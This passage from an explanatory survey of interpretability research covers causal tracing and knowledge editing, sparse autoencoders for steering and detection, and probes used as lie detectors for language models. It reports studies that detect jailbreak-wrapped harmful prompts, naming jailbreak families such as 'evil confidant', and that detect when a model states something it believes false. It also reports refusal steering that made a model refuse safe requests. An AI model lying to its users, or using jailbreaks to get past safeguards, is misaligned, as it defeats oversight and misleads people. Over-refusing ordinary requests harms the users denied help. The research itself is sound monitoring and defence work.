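Hase and colleagues checked this with 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, produced correctly before editing. Many of the facts traced to layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT normally edit. The researchers used ROME to edit each fact at nine different layers, and scored each edit by the rise in the new answer's probability as a share of the maximum possible rise.

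The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The edited layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

The result also held when they scored edits on reworded prompts or similar subjects, used other editing methods, or pursued other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. These checks matter because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer they tested except the last, which may have left tracing little to explain. Across the other conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left plenty for tracing to explain, but it never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing did best on an artificial task that resembled it, where the editor had to make the model give the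 right answer despite noise in the subject. Even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

So ROME's edits worked, but the explanation for why they worked at that layer was unsupported. Hase and colleagues showed that a fact's causal trace does not help choose which layer to edit. They did not show that the middle layers store no facts, or that layer 6 is a bad place to edit.

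### Why other layers work

An edit can override a fact without changing the layers that store it. Because layers add to a word's list of numbers instead of overwriting it, an edit at layer 5 can add enough "Paris" to outweigh the "Seattle" that layers 16 to 20 contribute. Hase and colleagues propose this as a possible explanation, and summarise it as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They still find it puzzling, because a transformer's layers are not generally interchangeable.

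ROME's method for finding v\* makes overriding easier. It searches for any output at the chosen layer that leads to "Paris", whether or not that layer held "Seattle" before. A successful edit therefore shows that the rest of the model responds to such an output.

A similar result holds for truthfulness. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) used probes to pick 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads as the likely location of truthful answering. Optimising a change at only those heads made the model about as truthful as fine-tuning without that restriction did, but the same procedure often worked just as well at 16 random heads.

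Causal tracing can also point to different layers for the same fact when the prompt is reworded. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16 with the wording "is in the middle of", to layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and to layer 20 with a third wording. An engineer who wanted to edit one layer would have three candidates.

Some researchers still choose layers by tracing. *Moir* (2026), which proposes a new editing method, traces six models and edits the block of layers with the largest total effect. Others skip tracing. *CounterMoral* (2026), which tests whether editing can change a model's moral judgements, applies ROME at the default layer in EasyEdit, a software library. A default layer is reasonable if somebody has tested edits there, and such tests are better evidence than a trace.

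### Edits under harder tests

Even without the explanation, ROME could still be a good editing tool. The original tests mostly measured whether the new answer had become likelier than the old one in a short prompt. Meng and colleagues acknowledged that ROME changes only one fact at a time and that they designed it for studying how models store knowledge, not for practical use on a large scale. They also acknowledged that edits work in only one direction. For example, editing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" doesn't change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle".

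Changing one fact also changes others that depend on it. If the Space Needle were in Paris, it would be in France, and its visitors would pay in euros. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced a benchmark for these related facts and found that prominent editing methods often failed to update them consistently. A simple method that makes the edit through the prompt, without changing any weights, scored best.

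Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested edited models on negated prompts. In one example, they edited models to give the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue as English instead of French, then asked them to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". The edited models still tended to answer "English". After Llama-3-8B was edited with each of nine methods based on ROME's approach, it gave the new answer to between 67% and 77% of negated prompts on one dataset. On another dataset it did so for only 4% to 8%, so the failure is less uniform than the paper claims when it concludes that every method collapses on every dataset. Some of the failure may also reflect a general weakness with negation that editing did not cause.

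In their other test, whose result is harder to dismiss, they asked an edited model whether the new statement was true or false. After editing with MEMIT, a version of ROME for many facts that spreads the change over several layers, Qwen2.5-7B gave the new answer to 93.4% of direct prompts. But it judged only 37.3% of the statements correctly, which is below the 50% expected from guessing.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, examined how model edits are scored. They collected 19,249 ordinary quiz questions and used six editing methods to correct the ones a model got wrong. The methods succeeded about 96% of the time under the standard test, but their average success rate on Llama-2-7b-chat was 38.5% under realistic conditions.

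The standard test was easier in four ways:

- It used the exact prompt from the edit, while the realistic test added context such as task instructions.
- It gave the model the correct answer so far before asking for each next piece. A model that got "Wilhelm" wrong would still receive "Wilhelm" before it had to produce "Conrad Röntgen".
- It cut the reply off at the length of the correct answer, hiding whatever the model would have written next.
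- It gave credit for partly correct answers. In the realistic test, another language model judged the whole reply right or wrong.

Cutting off the reply made an especially large difference. With ROME on Llama-3-8b and no added instructions, edits succeeded 95.4% of the time when the tester cut off the reply and 47.8% when the model ended it on its own. Some edited models gave the right name and then repeated it or added something false. A user may mind a repeated name less than a wrong one, so the realistic score partly measures how well a model finishes its reply.

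The table gives results for Llama-2-7b-chat. The last column shows success after 1,000 edits made one after another, measured on a smaller set of questions.

| Method | Standard test, one edit | Realistic test, one edit | Realistic test, 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (FT-M) | 100% | 61.1% | 53.1% |
| ROME | 95.5% | 58.5% | 0.1% |
| MEMIT | 92.9% | 55.2% | 0.2% |
| MEND | 94.2% | 33.3% | 0% |
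| WISE | 99.8% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| GRACE | 98.3% | 1.2% | 1.5% |

On single edits, ROME and MEMIT scored well above the 38.5% average, which GRACE and WISE, two methods that store new facts in added components, pulled down. On Llama-3-8b, ROME beat fine-tuning by 69.1% to 56.0%. But keeping a model up to date takes many edits, and after 1,000 edits with ROME, the model answered almost none of the edited or unrelated questions correctly.

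Fine-tuning was always the obvious baseline, but earlier comparisons may have underrated it. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) point out that editing researchers had usually trained a model on one fact until it learned it, then moved to the next, so learning later facts disrupted earlier ones. Going through all the facts repeatedly in small batches, as in ordinary training, worked much better. When they also chose more carefully which weights to train, fine-tuning became one of the leading methods.

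Researchers have since made long runs of edits much less destructive. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, found that MEMIT and AlphaEdit, a later method with more safeguards for existing knowledge, both failed after about 2,000 edits in a row. Methods that ignore earlier edits can let the weights grow in proportion to the number of edits. To prevent this, they keep a running record of past keys, so that each update produces the same weights as solving for all the edits together. In theory, the weights then stay within a fixed bound.

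This change prevents much of the collapse, but the edits are still imprecise. After 10,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen3-8B, MEMIT still succeeded on 91.3% of them, and the model scored 70.5% on a general knowledge test, compared with 72.5% after the first 1,000. But only 49.0% of edits carried over to reworded prompts, and the model kept its original output on only 8.8% of the prompts where it should not have changed. The success rate also measures only whether the target is the most probable output, which is an easier test than the realistic quiz.

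### The case for localization

Defenders of localization, the search for the components responsible for a behaviour, can point out that Hase and colleagues credit causal tracing with showing the importance of the subject's last token, and that ROME does work better there than at other tokens. Hase and colleagues also tested short factual prompts on fairly small models, and they warn that other kinds of knowledge or larger models might behave differently.

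Tracing may also be a better guide to editing in some models than in others. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that generate text by filling in blanks instead of writing from left to right. In one of them, LLaDA, tracing results and editing success had a correlation of 0.98 across layers. In another, Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits kept working in later layers where the tracing effect had faded. An engineer can't know which kind of model they have without trying the edits, so the paper chose its layers by measuring editing success directly.

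Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, offer the strongest defence of restricting edits to particular components, but they do not defend causal tracing. In their experiments, editing only the components that tracing picked often worked no better than changing the whole model. They argue that methods like tracing, which measure effects on the final answer, tend to pick components that turn a remembered fact into words. An edit there can leave the fact intact, so the model can still produce it in another format.

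They looked instead for the layers that add the fact to the model's activations. For athletes and their sports, they trained probes at each layer and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose sharply. They then fine-tuned only the MLPs in those layers to give each athlete a different sport. For comparison, they also fine-tuned components chosen in other ways, including at random. On multiple-choice questions, a format not used in the edits, the model edited with their method gave the new sport over 40 percentage points more often than the others.

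They also tried to restore the old facts by retraining the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and testing them on the other half. The models recovered as much as 63% of the supposedly forgotten facts after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the fact-lookup layers. Using probes, they found that the early layers still represented the original sport almost perfectly after tracing-guided edits.

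Unlike a single successful edit, this comparison gives evidence that the location matters, because the same training worked less well at other locations. The evidence covers only sets of 16 or 64 facts, and the retraining test was informative only for the athletes. When Guo and colleagues changed the sport of every basketball player at once, for example, most choices of location did about equally well. Finding the right layers also took manual analysis, and CounterFact needed a different procedure because its answers don't fall into a few categories that a probe can learn.

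## Sparse autoencoders as a way to classify, steer and edit

Guo and colleagues could use probes to find the layers that supply an athlete's sport because they already knew to look for sports. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't need that knowledge, because it learns its dictionary of latents from the activations alone. Researchers hoped that the latents would work well for detecting concepts, steering models and deleting knowledge. When they compared SAEs with simpler methods on these tasks, the simpler methods usually performed better.

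### What the training rewards

An SAE takes in x, the list of numbers that a model has computed for one word at one layer. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) describe in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the encoder first calculates how active each latent is:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + cᵢ)

Here wᵢ is a list of learned weights, cᵢ is a learned constant, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The decoder has a direction dᵢ for each latent and a learned offset b, and rebuilds the activations as

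x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise the average, over a very large sample of text, of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term measures the rebuilding error, the second penalizes active latents, and λ sets the balance between them. Multiplying by ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the direction, prevents the SAE from lowering the penalty by combining tiny activities with very long directions. Other designs enforce sparsity differently; a TopK SAE, for example, keeps a fixed number of the most active latents for each word and sets the rest to zero.

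This formula doesn't measure whether a latent makes sense to a person or helps with a task. As an invented example, suppose a model represents "this is a request" along one axis and "this is harmful" along another, and harmful requests have the activations (3, 4). An SAE with one latent for each axis and an SAE with a single latent pointing at (3, 4) both rebuild these activations exactly, but the penalty is 3 + 4 = 7 times λ for the first and 5 times λ for the second. If most of the harmful text in the training sample consists of requests, training will tend to favour the merged latent, although an engineer who wants to detect all kinds of harmful text would want a separate latent for harm. The SAE is also less likely to learn rare concepts, because leaving one out barely changes an average over millions of words.

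### From describing a model to steering it

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs on a very small, one-layer language model. One latent responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the model's training text but 81% of the text on which the latent was active. No single neuron responded specifically to Arabic script. The neuron whose activity most closely matched the latent's responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

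They also checked what the latent did by giving the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and holding the latent at its highest observed value. They reported that the resulting text fitted the label. This tested a description of the latent, but they also listed monitoring a model and changing its behaviour "in predictable ways" among the things that a good dictionary would make possible. After a long search, they had found no single measure of whether a dictionary was good, so they relied on several partial signals, including whether the latents seemed to make sense.

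In 2024, Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic's customers were already using. Their three dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active for any one word, and the rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the originals. Some latents responded to security flaws in code, to deception or to bioweapons, which suggested uses in safety. They warned against reading too much into this, since a model can represent lies without lying. They also called the training loss "only a proxy" for their goal of finding interpretable latents that explain the model's behaviour. The 2026 edition of their paper, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, still lists the lack of rigorous ways to check whether latents meet that goal as a significant limitation.

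For 24 hours in May 2024, Anthropic let the public talk to a version of Claude in which it had turned up a latent that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When users asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Anthropic's announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, described the intervention as "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, set out how this kind of steering works. The engineer fixes one latent at a chosen value α, rebuilds the activations, and adds back the SAE's original reconstruction error, x − x̂. Everything else cancels, which leaves

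x′ = x + (α − fᵢ(x)) dᵢ

This is ordinary steering along the direction dᵢ, except that the direction comes from the SAE's dictionary instead of labelled pairs of statements. An SAE can therefore improve on ordinary steering only if its dictionary contains better directions, or contains directions for concepts that have no labelled examples.

The bridge demonstration showed that one direction had a large and recognisable effect, but not a very precise one, since the model brought up the bridge in reply to most questions. The label also fit the latent only loosely. Templeton and colleagues found that the latent's strongest activations were almost all references to the bridge, while weaker ones included other bridges and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of notes on the paper, argues that most of the text that activates the latent has nothing to do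 with the Golden Gate Bridge, and that naming latents after their strongest examples gives "a false sense of security".

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024) reported a more systematic test of steering, using 29 latents related to social bias and politics. The researchers turned each latent up and down and gave the model multiple-choice tests of bias, political opinion and general knowledge. At steering strengths between −5 and 5, the model kept most of its general knowledge. Beyond that range its accuracy dropped sharply, and at the extremes the model could become unusable.

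Within the usable range, some effects matched the labels. Turning up a latent for anti-abortion views increased the model's choice of anti-abortion answers by 50%. Other effects did not match:

- A latent labelled "gender bias awareness" raised the score for gender bias by 10%, and the score for age bias by 13%.
- The anti-abortion latent increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a latent about immigration itself changed them by only 3.9%.

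Two latents, one for neutrality and one for considering multiple perspectives, gave the best results. They reduced all nine kinds of bias on one test with little loss of accuracy. So steering could work, but the labels weren't a reliable way to choose latents. Anthropic's explanation was that people label a latent based on the text that activates it, and nothing in the method makes its effects match that text. In a small additional check, writing an instruction in the prompt was about as well targeted as steering.

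### Detecting harmful requests

A detector only has to read activations, so misleading effects don't matter. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of SAEs as detectors. They had no ground truth for which concepts a model uses, but they reasoned that if SAEs were a real advance, SAEs should help with some task that people can score without referring to interpretability.

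They chose to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, an open chatbot model. A harmful prompt still counted as harmful if it contained a jailbreak, a text designed to get past a model's safeguards, and the model went along with it. The researchers used 4,046 prompts for training and another 1,014 from the same sources for validation. To test the detectors under distribution shift, they took 3,850 prompts from other datasets and disguised them in ways that the training data did not contain:

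| | Training prompts | Shifted prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks added to harmful requests | Four, including role-play instructions and an optimised string of characters | Two others, called "evil confidant" and "Pliny" |
| Harmless tasks wrapped around harmful-looking text | Count the words; ignore one instruction in a list | Repeat the text in capitals; find synonyms for key words |

The baseline was a dense linear probe, which can use every number in the activations, while the SAE probes could use only a few latents. Smith and colleagues expected the dense probe to learn accidental patterns in the training data, and hoped that a probe built from a few meaningful latents would generalize better to the shifted prompts.

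Contrary to expectation, the probes built on sparse autoencoder latents lost more accuracy on the shifted prompts than the dense probe did. Each probe was scored by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one (1 is perfect, and 0.5 is guessing). The dense probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and 0.999 on the shifted ones. The best single latent couldn't fit the training data. Probes with five or more latents closed most of the gap, and about 20 latents were enough to fit the training set and do well on validation, but not to match the dense probe on the shifted prompts.

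One possible reason was that the SAEs had learned from general text, not conversations. Smith and colleagues therefore trained them further on chat data, but this closed only about half the gap to the dense probe. They also trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstructed activations x̂. On shifted prompts, it scored lower than a dense probe trained on the original activations, by 0.048 with the original SAE and 0.039 with the chat-trained one. The reconstruction had lost information that the probe needed, even though accurate reconstruction is one of the two things SAE training rewards.

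Smith and colleagues could not tell why the few latents did worse. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the SAE may have learned the right concepts badly or missed some of them. The task also left SAEs almost no room to do better than the dense probe, which scored 0.999. An engineer choosing a detector for this job would still pick the dense probe, which was more accurate and didn't require an SAE. After this result and similar ones from other groups, the team gave SAE research a lower priority.

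In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader test. They collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline had run on the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. They compared SAE probes that used 16 or 128 latents with five standard kinds of classifier trained directly on the activations.

Training many SAE probes on 113 datasets and reporting the best test scores will produce some wins by luck. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues imagined an engineer who chooses the method with the best validation score for each dataset, then tests only that method. They asked whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the engineer's results. With plenty of balanced training data, the engineer would choose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score would be slightly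 lower than without SAE probes.

They had expected that, since good data leaves little for an SAE to add. They therefore made the problem harder in four ways:

- Scarce data: as few as two training examples.
- Unbalanced data: between 5% and 95% of examples in one class.
- Wrong labels: up to half of the training labels flipped at random.
- Distribution shift: eight datasets with changes such as another language, or cartoon characters in place of historical figures.

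SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in the first two conditions. In the other two, wrong labels and distribution shift, the validation data would have misled the engineer, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, a standard linear classifier. The SAE probe did no better on average with wrong labels and often did worse under distribution shift.

The latents' labels helped to explain some of the failures. One task was to recognise the phrase "living room", with test sentences in another language. The probe's eight latents included one for mentions of living rooms and one for "objects and materials related to scientific experiments". When another language model ranked the latents by relevance and the researchers kept only the top-ranked one, the AUC under distribution shift rose by 0.024. It rose by 0.052 on a second task, but a third task needed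 all eight latents. Being able to read a detector's inputs and discard irrelevant ones is an advantage of SAEs, but it wasn't large enough to change the overall result.

### Steering against a prompt

The obvious rival to steering a chatbot is telling it what to do. AxBench, a benchmark from 2025, made this comparison with free-form replies, where earlier benchmarks had tested only a few methods on a small scale. In each test, a model answers an ordinary instruction, such as "Write a poem", while the tester tries to bring in a concept, such as baseball. As Jørgensen and Hansen describe the scoring, another language model rates the reply from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is

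3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but a zero on any of the three makes the score zero. A steered model that rambles about baseball and never writes the poem therefore scores zero. Prompting scored far higher than steering with SAEs, which did worse than even simple baselines. Prompting also beat LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights.

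Jørgensen and Hansen argue that AxBench underrated SAEs because it used poor labels. Its labels came from Neuronpedia, a public website where a language model had named latents based on the text that activated them. The researchers instead matched latents to topics using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums that users had tagged with subjects such as "baseball". They looked for latents that were active in posts with a given tag and inactive in other posts, dropped those that seemed to have little effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches. They also tuned the steering strength for each latent separately, whereas by their account AxBench used one strength for all.

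With these changes, steering on several forums did about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline but worse than prompting. Better labels explain only part of the improvement, since latents selected by the new procedure also steered better than randomly chosen ones when both kept their old Neuronpedia labels. The filter for effects on output contributed modestly, so most of the improvement didn't depend on testing effects in advance.

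This is good evidence that AxBench's SAE scores reflected the choice of latents and labels as well as the dictionary. But this fix uses thousands of tagged posts, and SAEs were attractive mainly because they needed no labelled data. Because only the 50 best matches were kept, the result also shows only what a dictionary can do when it has a suitable latent, and an engineer may need a concept for which it has none. Jørgensen and Hansen call SAE steering "controlled damage" to the model and don't recommend it for products. They see its value in research, where a successful intervention helps confirm what a latent represents.

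The evidence is mixed on whether SAEs that are easier to interpret are also better for steering. Jørgensen and Hansen cite a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues that found some correlation between interpretability and steering performance, most clearly for SAEs that use very few latents at a time. But in Jørgensen and Hansen's own experiments, the sparser SAEs were not much better at steering. A clear label is therefore a reason to try a latent, but only weak evidence that steering with it will work.

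Steering can also damage a model's other abilities. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) used a latent to make Phi-3 Mini, a small chatbot model, refuse harmful requests. The steered model also refused more safe requests and scored lower on tests of factual recall and reasoning. It never refused a question on those tests, so excessive caution does not obviously explain the lower scores. An engineer can weaken the steering to reduce the damage, but the model then refuses fewer harmful requests.

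Engineers may be able to avoid the worst latents without trying them all. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) steered 300 latents in each of four models and measured their stability (whether a latent pushed the model's output the same way in different contexts) and collateral change (how many latents further along in the model changed for a given effect on the output). Duan then tried to predict both from properties that can be calculated without steering, such as how closely a latent's direction resembles others in the dictionary.

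The predictions worked to some extent in all four models, but selecting latents by them had different benefits in each. In GPT-2, the latents that Duan predicted would be clean were more stable and caused less collateral change than those predicted to be messy. In Pythia-70M, they were more stable but did not cause less collateral change. In Llama-3.1-8B, they were no more stable, but collateral change per unit of effect was about a quarter lower (0.209 against 0.281). Gemma-2-2B showed only a slight reduction in collateral change. The most useful property to look at also varied between models, so an engineer with a new model would have to steer a sample of latents before trusting the predictions for the rest. Collateral change is also only a proxy for harm that a user would notice, because it measures changes in other latents.

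### Deleting knowledge and bias

Steering can also suppress a latent. If the latent represents a dangerous subject, suppressing it might stop the model from using what it knows about that subject. Farrell and colleagues tried this in 2024 with knowledge relevant to bioweapons. According to Kantamneni and colleagues, fixing the related latents at chosen values removed the knowledge less effectively than existing methods.

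A more encouraging result came from SHIFT, a technique by Marks and colleagues for removing unwanted information from a classifier. They trained a classifier on gender-biased data, switched off the latents that appeared to concern gender, and found that the classifier became less biased. This use of labels is attractive because a person can decide what the classifier should ignore without collecting unbiased data. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, a later critique, argues that the task was too easy to validate the method, because the improvement came from latents tied to particular words. A dictionary that had learned only which words are gendered could have passed the test, but it might not help with a bias that no single word reveals.

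Removing latents also requires identifying which ones matter. A common way is to set each latent to zero and measure how much worse the model's predictions become. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that this ranking can be badly misleading. They trained several SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the random seed, and the latents ranked most important were less reproducible than random ones. On average, 47 of the top 50 latents in one SAE had no match in another, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random.

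They traced the problem to a few extremely large activations, which put most of the variation along a single direction. A TopK SAE can rebuild that direction from many different sets of latents. The latents in such a set also point partly in other directions, where they cancel one another out. Switching one off breaks the cancellation and makes the model's predictions worse, even though the latent may not represent anything by itself.

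The same dominant direction can inflate the usual measure of reconstruction accuracy. If 99% of the variation lies along one direction, an SAE that captures only that direction, but does so perfectly, scores 99%. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B accounted for 99.96% of all variation but missed 33% of the variation outside the dominant direction.

Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards can repair the fault. With this correction, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 latents in the affected models recurred from one SAE to another. The two Gemma 2 models tested did not have the problem. But an engineer who deleted "important" latents from an uncorrected SAE for GPT-2 would mostly have deleted latents that arose by chance in one training run.

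### Dictionaries of random directions

Such large disagreement between training runs raises the question of how well a dictionary would perform with hardly any training. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tests SAEs much as the weight randomization test had tested attribution maps, but it randomizes parts of the SAE instead of the model.

The first test used artificial activations whose true directions were known. Each activation was a mixture of about 20 directions from a list of 3,200, some far more common than others. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and the right level of sparsity, so the conditions were favourable. All four designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions. TopK, the best, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common.

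When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, a related design that limits the average number of active latents instead of the number for each word, recovered 3 of the 3,200 while accounting for about 67% of the variation. An autoencoder can therefore rebuild activations well whether it finds nearly all of the true directions or almost none. The percentages don't carry over to language models, whose activations may be structured quite differently from these mixtures, but a good rebuilding score doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the true directions there either.

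Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on real activations, mostly from Gemma-2-2B, while keeping some randomly set parts fixed. One version had random decoder directions, and another had random encoder weights. The table compares them with fully trained SAEs.

| Test | Fully trained | Random decoder | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variation accounted for | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy at detecting a concept from one latent | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
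| Score for editing one attribute and no others | 0.72–0.74 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The first row is for one SAE design and the other two rows are for another, so only comparisons within a row are fair. In the editing test, the researchers might replace some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", so that the model places Paris in Japan but still says that its people speak French.

Training clearly helped with reconstruction and editing, but it made no difference to detecting a concept from one latent, at least when only the decoder was random. The tester picks the best latent from a dictionary of 73,728, and among so many, some will match the concept by chance. A good detection score is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own concepts.

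A third version came much closer to the trained SAEs. Its decoder directions started at random and could move during training, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point (1 means the same direction, and 0 means perpendicular). It accounted for 79% of the variation and scored as high as 0.78 on editing. To test interpretability, one language model labelled a latent, and another used the label to predict which of 100 further passages would activate it. The predictions were right 88% of the time for this version and 90% for the trained SAE.

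Korznikov and colleagues report this as a near-tie with random baselines, but the third version is less random than that implies. When a direction has a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point, training can still account for 36% of its squared length, and the encoder was also trained. The versions with completely random parts are a fairer baseline, and trained SAEs beat them on two of the three measures in the table. Still, about 30% of the latents with a random encoder had labels that predicted their activity more than 70% of the time. So a sensible label can come from structure in the text and the model's activations that a random direction also picks up. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves.

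Delisle and Tan report that on SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for SAEs, those with a better balance of reconstruction accuracy and sparsity were not reliably better at detecting concepts, separating them or producing clear labels. This was already a reason to test SAEs on more than reconstruction. Several of the null tests used SAEBench tasks, so a good score on those tasks also needs to be compared with a random baseline.

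### Finding faults in data

SAEs did help Smith and colleagues find a flaw in their training data, a use they had not set out to test. Early in the project, they looked at which latents best separated the harmful training prompts from the harmless ones. One of the best responded to question marks. Every harmful prompt turned out to be an instruction, while the harmless prompts included questions, so a detector could have scored well by looking for question marks. They corrected this and other formatting differences before running the main comparison.

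That correction also helped the dense probe, which might otherwise have learned the same shortcuts and done worse on the shifted prompts. The published comparison therefore leaves out some of what the SAE contributed. Smith and colleagues doubt they would have noticed the question marks using only linear probes, unless they had also read the prompts by hand.

Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar use for an SAE in a dataset of sentences labeled grammatical or ungrammatical. Smith and colleagues report that one latent predicted grammaticality about as well as the dataset's own labels, because so many of those labels were wrong. But Kantamneni and colleagues could get comparable insights without an SAE, by running an ordinary linear probe over a large collection of general text and reading the passages that scored highest. If a probe meant to detect harm scores passages without question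 marks highest, the engineer gets the same clue as from an SAE.

SAEs can therefore be useful for discovery even when other methods could find the same things. A dictionary lets an engineer look through many possible explanations at once, including ones that nobody thought to label. The engineer can then check an explanation directly, for example by counting the question marks in two sets of prompts, which takes minutes. The latent doesn't have to be faithful to the model's computation for this purpose, because the engineer is looking for a fault in the data. Smith and colleagues point out that, for the same reason, the SAE can belong to a different model. An engineer could use the public SAEs for Gemma 2 to screen a dataset before training a detector on a larger model that has no SAEs.

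## Probes as lie detectors

The dense probes that outperformed SAEs at detecting harmful requests were trained on reliable labels, because a person can read a request and judge whether it is harmful. Lies are harder to label, since a false reply may be a mistake. Most researchers who build lie detectors say a model lies when it states something it believes to be false. They usually take its belief to be whatever it says consistently when it has no reason to lie. They hope a probe can tell a lie from a mistake even when a reader of the reply cannot.

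### From activations to a verdict

The simplest lie detector starts out as a truth detector. Researchers collect statements, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Rome is the name of a country", and label each one true or false. They run the model on every statement and record h, the activations at one layer for the last word, because by then the model has processed the whole sentence. They then fit

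p = σ(w · h + b)

where w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. Other researchers train on text that follows an instruction to be honest or dishonest, so that a high score means dishonesty.

A probe gives each reply a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a reply is flagged as a lie. The usual method is to run the probe on ordinary replies, which are presumably honest, and set the threshold so that the probe flags 1% of them. With 1,000 ordinary replies, the threshold would be just below the tenth-highest score. The false positive rate in use will also be about 1%, as long as the honest replies in use resemble the ordinary ones. The true positive rate is the share of lies that score above the threshold.

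Balanced accuracy depends on the probe's threshold, unlike the AUC, the ranking score from the previous section. It is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest replies not flagged, so guessing gives 0.5. A probe with a good AUC can still have a balanced accuracy near 0.5 if its threshold is too high or too low.

### The first truth probes

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) trained a truth probe without labels, relying on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. They wanted a method that would still work on questions whose answers people cannot check.

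They take a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and write it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". The probe gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻. Training minimises the average, over many questions, of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. Before training, Burns and colleagues subtract the average activations of the "Yes" versions from the activations of each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", so that the probe cannot just detect which word came last.

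Across five models and ten datasets, the probe answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a classifier trained with labels. Another experiment put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to mislead the models. This had little effect on most of them, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggested that a probe could recover correct answers from a model even when the model's own answers were wrong.

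However, the formula doesn't refer to truth. A probe could satisfy it equally well by detecting which answer most people would give, or any other property that one version has and the other lacks. The formula also doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues reported whichever choice gave the higher accuracy, although they describe a way to choose without labels.

*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) used 6,084 statements, labeled true or false, about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, inventions and scientific facts. It trained probes on five of the topics and tested them on the sixth, to check that they had learned about truth and not about a particular subject. The probes did fairly well on the topic left out of training.

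Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated this on LLaMA 30b, a larger model, and also got good results. Accuracy was 81–83% on scientific facts, a topic missing from the probes' training data. They then rewrote some of the statements as negations, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to 37–41%, which is worse than guessing. When they added the original scientific facts and a set of negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy rose only to 53–60%.

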